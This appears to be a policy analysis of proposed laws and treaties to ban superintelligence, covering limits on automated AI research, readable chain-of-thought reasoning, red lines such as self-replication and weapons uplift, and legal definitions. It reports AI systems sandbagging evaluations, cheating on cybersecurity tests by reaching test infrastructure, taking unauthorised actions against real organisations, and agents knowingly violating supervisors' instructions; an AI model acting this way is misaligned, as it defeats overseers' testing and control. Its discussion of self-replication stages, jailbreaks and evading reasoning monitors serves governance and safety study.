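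Ginns and colleagues report that Anthropic's models write more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent in early 2025, and that AI leads 26% of its AI research and development work. At OpenAI, the number of workdays that agents put in per researcher rose elevenfold in five months of 2026. These figures don't measure how often a person approved the work in advance, so we can't tell from them whether the British bill would cover it. The bill also sets no number for "a substantial extent", and a court might well decide that 26% is enough.

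METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how help from AI affected progress at Anthropic. It found that the benchmark scores of the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. METR called its estimate very uncertain. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence, on the grounds that it might help competitors.

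By METR's estimate, AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic substantially. A ban on material autonomy would come too late to prevent all automation of research, but it could still stop AI from taking over the choice of what to study.

The same evidence weakens an assumption in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues left people free to run existing models partly because, in August 2025, those models did not clearly seem able to advance superintelligence research much. They wrote that once a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training. If METR's estimate is even roughly right, a treaty that took effect now would probably need some limits on using today's models for research. Those limits would be harder to enforce than a training limit, because inspectors would have to know what the models were working on as well as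 whether the chips were training anything.

Campaigners want companies to act before any treaty exists. In the Future of Life Institute statement *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a much narrower measure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait is voluntary, applies only to Anthropic and lets older models continue the same work. Treaty drafters might still learn from it, because Anthropic will have to decide, project by project, what counts as capabilities research.

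### Designs whose reasoning people cannot read

Today's leading models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, much as a person might do long division on paper. A single pass through the network can do only a limited amount of computation, so the model has to write something down and read it back. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, explains that developers can read these notes too, and stop the model if it appears to be planning something harmful. Other designs would let a model feed its internal numbers back into itself instead of writing words. Researchers call this unreadable reasoning "neuralese".

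The issue became urgent in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a "looped" design, which passes data through the same layers more than once before writing anything. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. Pachocki replied that Astra's depth, meaning how much it can compute before it must write, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some researchers were not reassured, because they think no company should take any step that makes reasoning less readable.

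Most published proposals on unreadable AI reasoning are milder than a ban. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to prefer designs that need written reasoning, all else being equal, until other methods give similar insight into models. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that the ability to scrutinise AI must not be given up to make it more capable. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wants companies to disclose how much unreadable reasoning their designs allow, including designs they use only internally (*Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*, 2026). Neither MIRI's draft nor ControlAI's mentions unreadable reasoning, but the technical body in MIRI's draft could in effect ban it in new monitored training runs by leaving such designs off the approved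 list.

An inspector would need a way to recognise a forbidden design. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed measuring the longest chain of calculations that doesn't pass through something a person can read. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this into a number that anyone with the design and the training plan can calculate before training starts. For a standard transformer, it is roughly

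depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

Width is how many numbers the model uses internally to represent each token, and context length is how many tokens it can take in at once. Both logarithms are rounded up. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 126 layers, a width of 16,384 (2^14) and a context length of 131,072 (2^17), so its depth is about 126 × (56 + 17 + 17), or 11,340. If a similar model fed its internal numbers back into itself 1,000 times before writing a word, its depth would be about 11 million.

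Among open models with written reasoning, Redwood Research found none above 17,000. A treaty could therefore set a cap of, say, 50,000, which would allow all of those models but prevent a model like Llama from looping more than four times. Such a cap would be better than a ban on looping, since running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once. However, even modest looping could matter, because doubling the depth would equal years of growth at the usual pace, according to Redwood Research.

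A ban on particular designs could also cover models whose reasoning people can read. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text and refines it over several passes instead of writing one token after another. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) believe it keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but they warn that future models of this kind might not.

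Depth is an imperfect measure too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because of long chains of trivial calculations, which Redwood Research considers a flaw in its own definition. A model with low depth can still write notes that nobody understands, because the measure ignores most changes made in post-training. Agents might also share internal data with one another in ways that add little depth.

Redwood Research suggests verification by outside experts, who would interview staff and take reports from whistleblowers without seeing the design. That might work between a company and an independent auditor, but rival governments would probably insist on seeing the code, as inspectors could in monitored training runs under MIRI's proposal.

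Banning unreadable reasoning would preserve a way to notice danger, but this helps only if somebody reads the reasoning and acts on it. Unreadable reasoning is not harmful in itself, and a superintelligence could be dangerous even if it explained its plans in plain English. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* also proposes making readable models cheaper to train, so that companies have less reason to abandon them.

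### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes restricting AI systems based on their properties, whatever their internal design. He argues that people should not build systems that combine high levels of autonomy (acting without close human supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them very well), at least until they know how to control them. A program that predicts protein shapes can be very good at that task without being general or autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. Aguirre's rules would impose the heaviest licensing and liability on systems that combine all three properties, and would ban those above his compute cap.

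A ban on systems that combine generality, intelligence and autonomy is more closely tied to loss of control than one based on a FLOP count. It also allows much ordinary work, since many useful products don't need all three properties. An inspector could test generality with a wide range of tasks, and intelligence by comparing the results with those of human experts. Autonomy is harder to test because much of it comes from software outside the model. An inspector could approve a model that only answers questions, and a programmer could turn it into an agent the same day by giving it access to tools and a loop that keeps asking it for the next step.

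Leading models already have all three to some degree, so a treaty would need to set a limit for each. Inspectors would also have to test models with the best available agent software, not just the software their developers supplied.

### Academic freedom, vague boundaries and safety research

Under Article VIII, a professor who taught a banned training method could be breaking the law. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that it is necessary here because the alternative might eventually be monitoring everyone's home computer. They hope to do negligible damage to research outside AI but accept that the restrictions within AI may have to be fairly broad.

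The drafters also point to precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed to avoid some genetic experiments. The drafters also cite cryptography, which the United States controlled as a military technology until 1996, but this example is less encouraging because PGP, a free encryption program released in 1991, spread around the world despite the controls.

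Critics can reasonably object that nobody knows in advance whether an experiment will "significantly" raise capability or "dramatically" reduce compute. The draft treaty would have the research division advise scientists who ask and move the boundary as the field changes. That makes the treaty easy to update but gives officials a lot of power over what scientists may study. Punishing people only for work the division had already classified as banned would be fairer, but anyone who discovered something new could then legally develop it until the division banned it.

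Safety research is the hardest case because it often uses the same methods as capabilities research. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers began largely as a way to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots much more useful. ControlAI's draft has no general exemption for safety work. Its definition of automated research includes designing evaluation methods and testing AI systems, so an AI agent that invented safety tests on its own could fall under the ban. A person charged with intentionally developing superintelligence could not argue in defence that the work was meant to be beneficial or was an adjunct to other research. Researchers could still use AI extensively if a person approved each stage, and a planned scheme would protect people who report accidental results.

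Some researchers want much more automation than that, because they hope AI will work out how to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble. They argue that the first systems able to do the research might be unsafe, and that even safe ones might not solve the problem quickly. This is a strong argument against advancing AI rapidly in the hope that automated safety research will keep pace, but a much weaker one against letting existing models work on safety under close supervision, which a well-drafted ban should allow.

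## Banning specified capabilities such as self-replication and weapons assistance

A treaty could prohibit dangerous capabilities without restricting the research methods that might produce them. Campaigners call such prohibitions red lines. They target the feared harm more directly than a compute limit does, since people worry about what a system can do. The main difficulty is proving that a system has crossed a red line.

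### What the lists contain

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five red lines. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would require developers to show, by thorough testing or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross these lines.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025. Its signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW. It asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, which they had not done by early December. Its organisers give examples but do not endorse any particular line, and they leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

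The table compares both lists with section 5 of the draft that ControlAI published before the British bill's introduction.

| Capability | IDAIS | *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, examples | ControlAI's draft, section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Copying or improving itself without human approval and help | Replicating or significantly improving itself without authorisation | Not listed |
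| Weapons of mass destruction | Substantially increasing people's ability to design them | Facilitating their development | Independently designing, making or obtaining them |
| Cyberattack | Autonomous attacks that cause serious losses | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Independently breaking into systems or networks |
| Deception and persuasion | Consistently misleading designers or regulators about the other red lines | Superhuman persuasion used to manipulate large populations | Independently persuading or deceiving people into seriously harmful acts |
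| Money and power | Unduly increasing its power and influence | Not listed | Independently obtaining enough money to buy infrastructure, services or staff |
| Escaping shutdown | Not listed | Systems that nobody can stop at once if control is lost | Not listed |

Weapons and cyberattack appear in every list, including one from the World Economic Forum (2025) that also has self-replication. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) includes the same capabilities and adds autonomous control of critical infrastructure. But agreeing on categories is much easier than agreeing on wording. The word "facilitates" is too broad, since even a chemistry textbook facilitates the development of weapons. IDAIS's phrase, "substantially increase", is better because it at least requires a comparison.

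ControlAI instead chose skills whose improvement suggests that a system is getting closer to superintelligence, which is how section 5 defines a precursor skill. Its list therefore serves as a list of warning signs as well as harms. Surprisingly, it omits self-replication, although Out-Law reported that Sobel told the Commons that superintelligence could replicate itself. The home secretary would have to add that skill later, with Parliament's approval.

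Section 5 covers only what a system can do "independently". A person's involvement does not count if it is nominal, or if the person merely supplies resources or carries out the system's directions. So if a novice follows a model's instructions in a laboratory, the model would still have the forbidden capability. But if a trained virologist directs the work and asks the same model for help with one difficult step, that help would probably fall outside the definition, even though the virologist may well be more dangerous than the novice.

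### Turning "no self-replication" into law

The worry about self-replication is that an AI system could get hold of its own weights, find or buy a computer, start a working copy there and keep it running when people try to stop it. Copying the weights is the easy part, since any program with access to them could do it with a single command.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) offers a definition of self-replication that a drafter could borrow. An AI agent replicates itself if it deploys a complete, working copy on other machines without human supervision, including the weights, the application code and the software they run in. This definition also covers some ordinary work. One of the report's tests asks an agent to balance the load across servers, which can mean starting more copies of a model when demand rises, and a cloud company might want an agent to do that.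 A law should therefore prohibit self-replication unless both the agent's operator and the machine's owner have permitted it. The operator's permission is not enough, because a criminal who releases a self-copying agent has authorised it to copy itself.

The drafter then needs a set of tasks to test models on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has a benchmark called RepliBench with 20 evaluations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them, covering four stages of self-replication: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, starting a copy and keeping it running. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled with the later stages.

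An average like that is a poor basis for a ban. A model that always completed three stages and always failed the fourth would average 75% but could never replicate. A model that succeeded 60% of the time at each of the four stages, independently, would have a lower average but would complete the whole chain in 0.6^4, or 13%, of attempts. In ten undetected attempts, it would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

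Testing the whole chain avoids this problem. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models whose weights anyone can download completed every step against simple targets, from breaking into a machine to running a copy on it. Leading models did so at substantially higher rates. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October, still calls the evidence on replication speculative. It weighed two 2025 studies with conflicting findings, and neither showed a model replicating and surviving through a realistic series of obstacles.

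The scope of a ban on self-replication depends on how well defended the target machines must be for replication to count. If poorly defended machines count, the treaty would outlaw models that are already on the internet, but if only well-defended ones do, it might not cover any model yet. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed at self-replication in real conditions, though it tested none released after October 2025, and the best models have improved a great deal since.

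Testers also have to choose a model's budget and its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a long task. AISI spent two weeks improving one scaffold, and the same model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved scaffold could also reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the original needed. A legal test should therefore fix the budget of tokens, time and money, and let inspectors use the best scaffold they can find or build.

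The success rate that counts as a violation also determines how much testing inspectors must do. AISI normally runs each task ten times. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time, and would then look safe. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, inspectors would need about 300 attempts without a success.

A treaty might ban any AI system that, starting with $1,000 and no human help, manages at least once in 300 attempts to get a working copy of itself onto a defended machine without permission and keep it there for a week. These figures are illustrative, and negotiators could dispute each of them. They would also need regular revision as scaffolds and computer defences improve.

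### Who tests, and when

Testers can't safely let a model try to self-replicate on the live internet, because a success would be what the treaty is supposed to prevent. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with internet access and some safety filters off. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. A sealed imitation of the internet is safer but less realistic, so a model that fails there might still succeed on the real internet.

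A developer that tests its own model has an obvious reason to want a low score. ControlAI's draft would let government inspectors bar the company from watching their tests or recording the details, which would make it harder to train a model to pass. Rival governments would find such an arrangement much harder to accept, because American inspectors who tested a Chinese model for cyberattack skills would learn how good it was, which China might reasonably regard as a military secret. Counting the FLOP used to train the model would reveal less.

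Testing a system only once, before release, would be too late if its developer already uses it internally, and too early to detect capabilities that a better scaffold might add later. Sanders and Casar have proposed an agency that would monitor leading systems for dangerous capabilities throughout the systems' life cycles. A treaty could require tests at fixed points during training, before internal use, and after any major change to the model or its scaffold.

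### Measuring help with weapons

Researchers assess weapons assistance by how much more a person can do with the model than with other sources, a difference they call uplift. They usually measure it by giving one group internet access and another group internet access plus AI models, then comparing how well the groups do on tasks that stand in for dangerous work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest such trial in a real laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into groups and gave them eight weeks to work through a series of virology-related tasks. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) switched off.

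Only four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, still describes a positive trend because the AI group did better on 16 of 17 narrower measures.

Tests on a computer give very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one set of virology questions, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, and those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 on its own outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions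 in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

A ban triggered by computer-based scores would probably have covered the leading models of 2025, while one triggered by the laboratory trial would have covered none. The usual explanation for this difference is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire only by doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans complicate that explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026. They analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 give better advice, so the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date. Another trial would be needed to find out whether better advice is enough to get novices through the practical work.

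A treaty should not treat "no significant difference" as proof of safety. With so few people finishing, the 2025 trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. A developer who wanted to find no significant difference could run a small trial. It would be safer to require evidence that the uplift is below a stated maximum, because developers would then have to run trials large enough to show it.

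If the comparison group may use last year's AI, each new model might add little enough to be legal, but these additions could amount to a very large increase. A fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would prevent this, though researchers will find it harder to maintain as AI becomes part of ordinary search engines.

Trials are also slow. The 2025 results came out in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* accepts that long studies do not fit commercial release schedules and suggests running one every six months to check whether faster tests are still reliable. It also calls for new kinds of studies to measure how much AI helps experts, though these are harder to design. A treaty body could use computer-based tests for each model and adjust the pass marks after every laboratory trial.

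### Skills that defenders need too

AISI tests whether models can find weaknesses in code and get past cryptographic checks, and notes that these skills are useful for both attack and defence. If a model found a mathematical flaw that halved the key strength of a new digital signature method from 128 bits to 64, an attacker would need 2^64 steps instead of 2^128, or about 18 billion billion times fewer.

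An AI model would need the same skill to find a flaw in a digital signature method whether the flaw was then published or exploited. If researchers published the flaw before anybody deployed the method, its designers could withdraw it and the discovery would do no damage. A spy agency could instead keep the flaw secret, wait for banks and governments to adopt the method, and then forge their signatures.

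Section 5 of ControlAI's draft might not cover code-breaking, since finding a mathematical weakness is not the same as breaking into a network. Another provision could cover it, because it would require developers to identify and manage capabilities that are likely to carry over into the listed skills. Mathematics and programming both carry over into code-breaking, and they are also much of what customers pay for.

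Biological capabilities are also dual-use. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks, because scientists need help with failed experiments and ambiguous results. A novice with bad intentions would need the same help. The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates dual-use chemicals by purpose and quantity, but a skill has no quantity, and its purpose can change with every user.

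### Having a capability, developing it and leaving it unguarded

IDAIS's statement that no system "should be able to" copy itself without approval would prohibit having the capability. A violation would be simple to prove in principle, because one successful test is enough and the developer's intentions don't matter. But a developer could break the rule by accident, because nobody can be sure of a model's abilities before training it.

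A model's failure to show a capability in a test proves much less than a success. The testers may have used a poor scaffold, or the model may have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). AISI found that models can sandbag when told to. It searched more than 2,700 of its test records and found no model that reasoned about sandbagging unprompted, although a few noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. A ban would give developers a new motive to train models to sandbag, and AISI found sandbagging harder to detect in models trained to imitate weaker ones. Sanders and Casar would have their agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but the evidence of removal would be low test scores, which have the same weakness.

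High scores can also mislead. The Decoder reports that every leading model AISI tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, in some cases by searching the internet for solutions. One model ran code on an outside service to get at AISI's test infrastructure, which was cheating but is also decent evidence of cybersecurity skill.

A ban on deliberate development requires evidence of what developers intended, such as their training data, the behaviour they rewarded and their internal messages. ControlAI's draft would make it an offence to engage in activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, meaning an increase that an expert evaluator would consider meaningful. Good intentions would be no defence, so a security company could be committing an offence if it trained an agent to break into its clients' networks, with their consent, to find vulnerabilities,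 because the agent could break into other networks just as well.

Accidental improvements could also lead to prosecution under the draft's recklessness rule. If a company's work results in a material improvement, the court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping to develop it. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company ignored the risk or acted unreasonably. Since most new general-purpose models write better code than their predecessors, nearly every leading developer would have to be ready to defend its conduct.

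The draft's main answer is compulsory precautions. Developers would have to filter dangerous material out of training data and avoid rewarding the listed skills. Inspectors could check both during training. AISI reports early evidence that filtering can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but it is unclear how precise the method can be. The government would have to review its reasons for the precautions at least every six months.

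Prohibiting only systems without safeguards would let defenders keep their tools. The Global Call's example on cyberattack takes this approach by forbidding "uncontrolled release". So does an American bill announced in July, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

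An inspector would then test the safeguards, with the safety classifiers left on, as well as the model's skill. AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. For two models released six months apart, the time rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours for requests about biological misuse. But AISI found such a jailbreak in every system it tested, so a treaty that required perfect safeguards would have banned them all. A treaty could instead set a minimum number of hours and raise it over time. Developers who publish their weights could hardly meet such a standard, because users can remove the safeguards cheaply.

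Safeguards against users suit biology and code-breaking better than self-replication, where the system itself might escape. Safeguards against escape would have to include isolated computers, tight limits on the system's permissions and a reliable way to shut it down. Few legitimate businesses need an agent that copies itself onto other people's machines, so a ban on deliberately training for that would do little harm. For skills that emerge without such training, ControlAI's draft would let the home secretary order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time if a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no rule.

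## Defining and banning superintelligence itself

The British and American bills prohibit both superintelligence and its warning signs, so their drafters had to define something nobody has seen. Some definitions compare a system with people, while others depend on whether it could overpower them.

### Cleverer than people or able to overpower them

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that is superior to humans at all cognitive tasks, and the word "all" sets a very high bar. If a court had to apply this definition, a company could escape conviction by finding one task that people still did better. It could even deliberately leave its system bad at one task, such as solving crosswords. This loophole does little to weaken the MIRI draft, which relies on limits on training and research to stop anyone from reaching superintelligence.

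The summary that Sanders and Casar published in early September 2026 combines both approaches. It covers a system that can "match or exceed" humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The bill they unveiled on 23 September appears to be narrower. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, describes a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call also refer to exceeding human cognition and don't mention matching it. If these accounts follow the bill's wording closely, its comparison with humans no longer covers a system that only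 equals them.

The definition in Section 3 of the British bill covers an AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities: the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It doesn't mention intelligence, except in the term it defines. The main clause of the version Sobel introduced, which Out-Law quotes, differs from ControlAI's earlier draft only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities".

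A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, treats a superintelligent system as a threat actor in its own right, unlike a nuclear weapon, which somebody has to use. Such a system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. This helps explain why a drafter might choose power over institutions as the test.

Even the same campaigners have used more than one definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Sobel also proposed, would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency. Its definition requires a system to act autonomously and be able to upend international stability, while section 3 requires neither. A 2025 US Senate bill would have officials assess advanced systems rather than ban them, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty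 on the If Anyone Builds It website for the book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, bases its definition on the power to destroy humanity.

| Text | What the system must be able to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Outperform humans at all cognitive tasks | Comparison |
| Sanders-Casar summary | Match or exceed humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or disempower humanity | Either |
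| Sanders-Casar bill, as reported | Beat humans in most domains or tasks, or destroy or disempower humanity | Either |
| 2025 Senate bill | Work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed humans across most domains, and potentially modify itself to escape control | Mostly comparison |
| British bill, section 3 | Seriously damage national security by defeating or sidelining the authorities | Power |
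| Kill switch amendment | Autonomously compromise national security, escape oversight and upend international stability | Power |
| If Anyone Builds It treaty | Think well enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Mostly power |

### What a court would have to decide

A court comparing a system with humans needs a list of domains and a standard of human performance. Suppose it settles on ten domains, each with the same number of tasks, and the system beats people at 90% of the tasks in four domains and 40% in the other six. The system is ahead in only four of the ten domains, but it wins 60% of all the tasks. The American bill's reported wording is "most domains or tasks", so a prosecutor could rely on the 60% figure.

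Power over institutions is closer to what people are afraid of, but nobody can test it by letting a system attack real institutions such as the police. A court would have to rely on war games, tests of separate skills and the opinions of experts, who would probably disagree. The answer would also depend on things outside the system. A model that is harmless on one computer might be dangerous on a million, and a model that could defeat a country's cyber defences this year might fail next year if the country improved them.

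Section 3 is also broader than its subject suggests, because it doesn't require a system to be good at many things or to act without a person's direction. If criminals used a narrow hacking program to black out the national grid, and the police could not trace them, the program might count as superintelligence because it had helped them "circumvent" a police force.

An international version would have to specify whose authorities count. If the treaty protected every member's authorities, a system able to overwhelm a state with 300 police officers would be illegal everywhere. Small states would have little reason to sign a treaty that counted only the great powers' authorities. The British offences bind the Crown, so the government could not exempt its own forces. Military planners would object to an international ban with the same rule because it would outlaw some AI systems designed to disable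 an enemy's army.

### Whether today's models already qualify

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments whose rules the player has to work out. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the result. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March, in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every environment.

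The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, in fields as different as architecture and video animation, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Fable 5.2 reached that standard on 41.3% of projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Kinniment and colleagues at METR measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. They also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

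A prosecutor relying only on the September summary could plausibly argue that someone has already broken the ban. "Match" requires only equal performance, which Astra achieved on the puzzles and the best models usually achieve on METR's coding tasks. Two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects might well count as "a broad range" of tasks. The lower score on the standard puzzle setup would not help OpenAI much, because adapting the setup raised the score to 100%, and the summary covers systems that are easy to modify.

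The defence would reply that Fable 5.2 did worse than a professional on nearly six projects in ten. The system also completes 27-hour jobs only half the time, and a client would expect more of a professional. Most of METR's tasks involve only one domain, software.

They could agree on every score and still disagree on the verdict, because the summary doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with. A randomly chosen adult could not design a building or animate a video to a client's standard, so Fable 5.2 would outperform that person on many of the projects where it falls short of professionals.

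The reported wording of the later bill favours the defence. A perfect score on puzzles that people can all solve is hard to describe as beating them, and the Remote Labor Index counts draws as successes. Even if Fable 5.2 beat the professional outright in all its successes, 41.3% is not most of the tasks. But this defence might not work for long. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a time horizon of 27 hours would reach 160 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work, in a little over nine months, which is less time than many criminal cases take to reach trial.

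None of these results shows whether a system could disempower humanity. The closest evidence is the Hugging Face incident, which Sanders mentioned when announcing the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Their behavior is alarming, but they were looking for answers to an assignment, and a jury would need much more evidence to conclude that they could overthrow a government.

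Casar has also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call. These include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the banned traits by the sponsors' own account. If the capacity alone is enough to trigger the ban, the objection is hard to answer, since any chatbot can write a convincing lie. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign, and a rule to watch for it would be much milder than a ban.

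The bill could take effect without settling any of this, because it would also pause work on advanced AI. Stan reports that the bill's official section-by-section summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 operations or more, so officials could enforce the pause by counting operations. Once the pause ended, they would have to decide what the permanent ban on superintelligence covers.

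### Prosecuting the attempt and the risk

ControlAI's draft also punishes attempts and reckless risk-taking, because nobody could legally build a superintelligence to test whether it meets the definition. Section 7 covers work designed to develop superintelligence or to facilitate its development. Facilitation includes automated AI research and work designed to materially improve a listed skill. A jury could therefore convict a company without considering whether any machine could defeat the British army. In most cases, the list of skills would matter far more than the definition in section 3.

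The presumption of substantial risk in section 8 could apply to a company with no such aim. Suppose it trains a general-purpose model in London, and the model's success rate at breaking into test networks rises from 20% to 45%. An expert would probably consider that increase meaningful, which is enough to trigger the presumption.

The prosecution would still have to show recklessness. The test would be what a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have done, so a leading laboratory would face a stricter standard than a student. If the company had failed to take a compulsory precaution that bears on the risk, such as filtering its training data, that would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. The draft doesn't include this exception in its presumption of substantial risk, so judges would have to decide whether a company could rebut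 that presumption.

Extra precautions count in the company's favour only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence. Training the model in a sealed bunker, in case it turned out to be superintelligent, would not count. The drafters evidently do not want companies to argue that taking the risk was safe because they could have contained the result.

Individuals have a narrow defence. An engineer would have to show that they did not intend to take part in work that might amount to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Anyone who worked on a leading model and had read the act would struggle to meet the second condition.

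Section 9, on deploying or operating a superintelligence, requires proof that the system is one. The clearest proof would be that it had already neutralised the armed forces or the police, and by then the state might be unable to enforce the law. The offences of intent and recklessness are much more useful because they can apply earlier.

However, they do not apply to work done wholly outside the UK, and a treaty could not simply copy them. Inspectors would find it very hard to prove what a foreign government intended. The treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website avoids this problem with a presumption of its own. If AI development breaks the treaty's training limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that its aim is superintelligence. Inspectors then have to prove only that a run exceeded, say, 10^24 FLOP, which is far easier than proving intent. But a hospital group that trained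 an unauthorised medical model with 2×10^24 FLOP would be in the same legal position as a secret superintelligence project. A treaty could reduce this unfairness by letting the developer rebut the presumption, although inspectors should be able to stop the run in the meantime.

### Too vague to ban?

Officials have doubts about the word "superintelligence." Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces an answer in which the British minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra wrote of "considerable debate and uncertainty" around superintelligence, but said its possible development must be taken seriously. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a similar remark in the House of Lords, that people are still debating how to define superintelligence and whether it is achievable. President Trump uses the word more loosely. He told the UN in September that he would call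 AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call. A ban that used the word this way would cover all AI, including spam filters.

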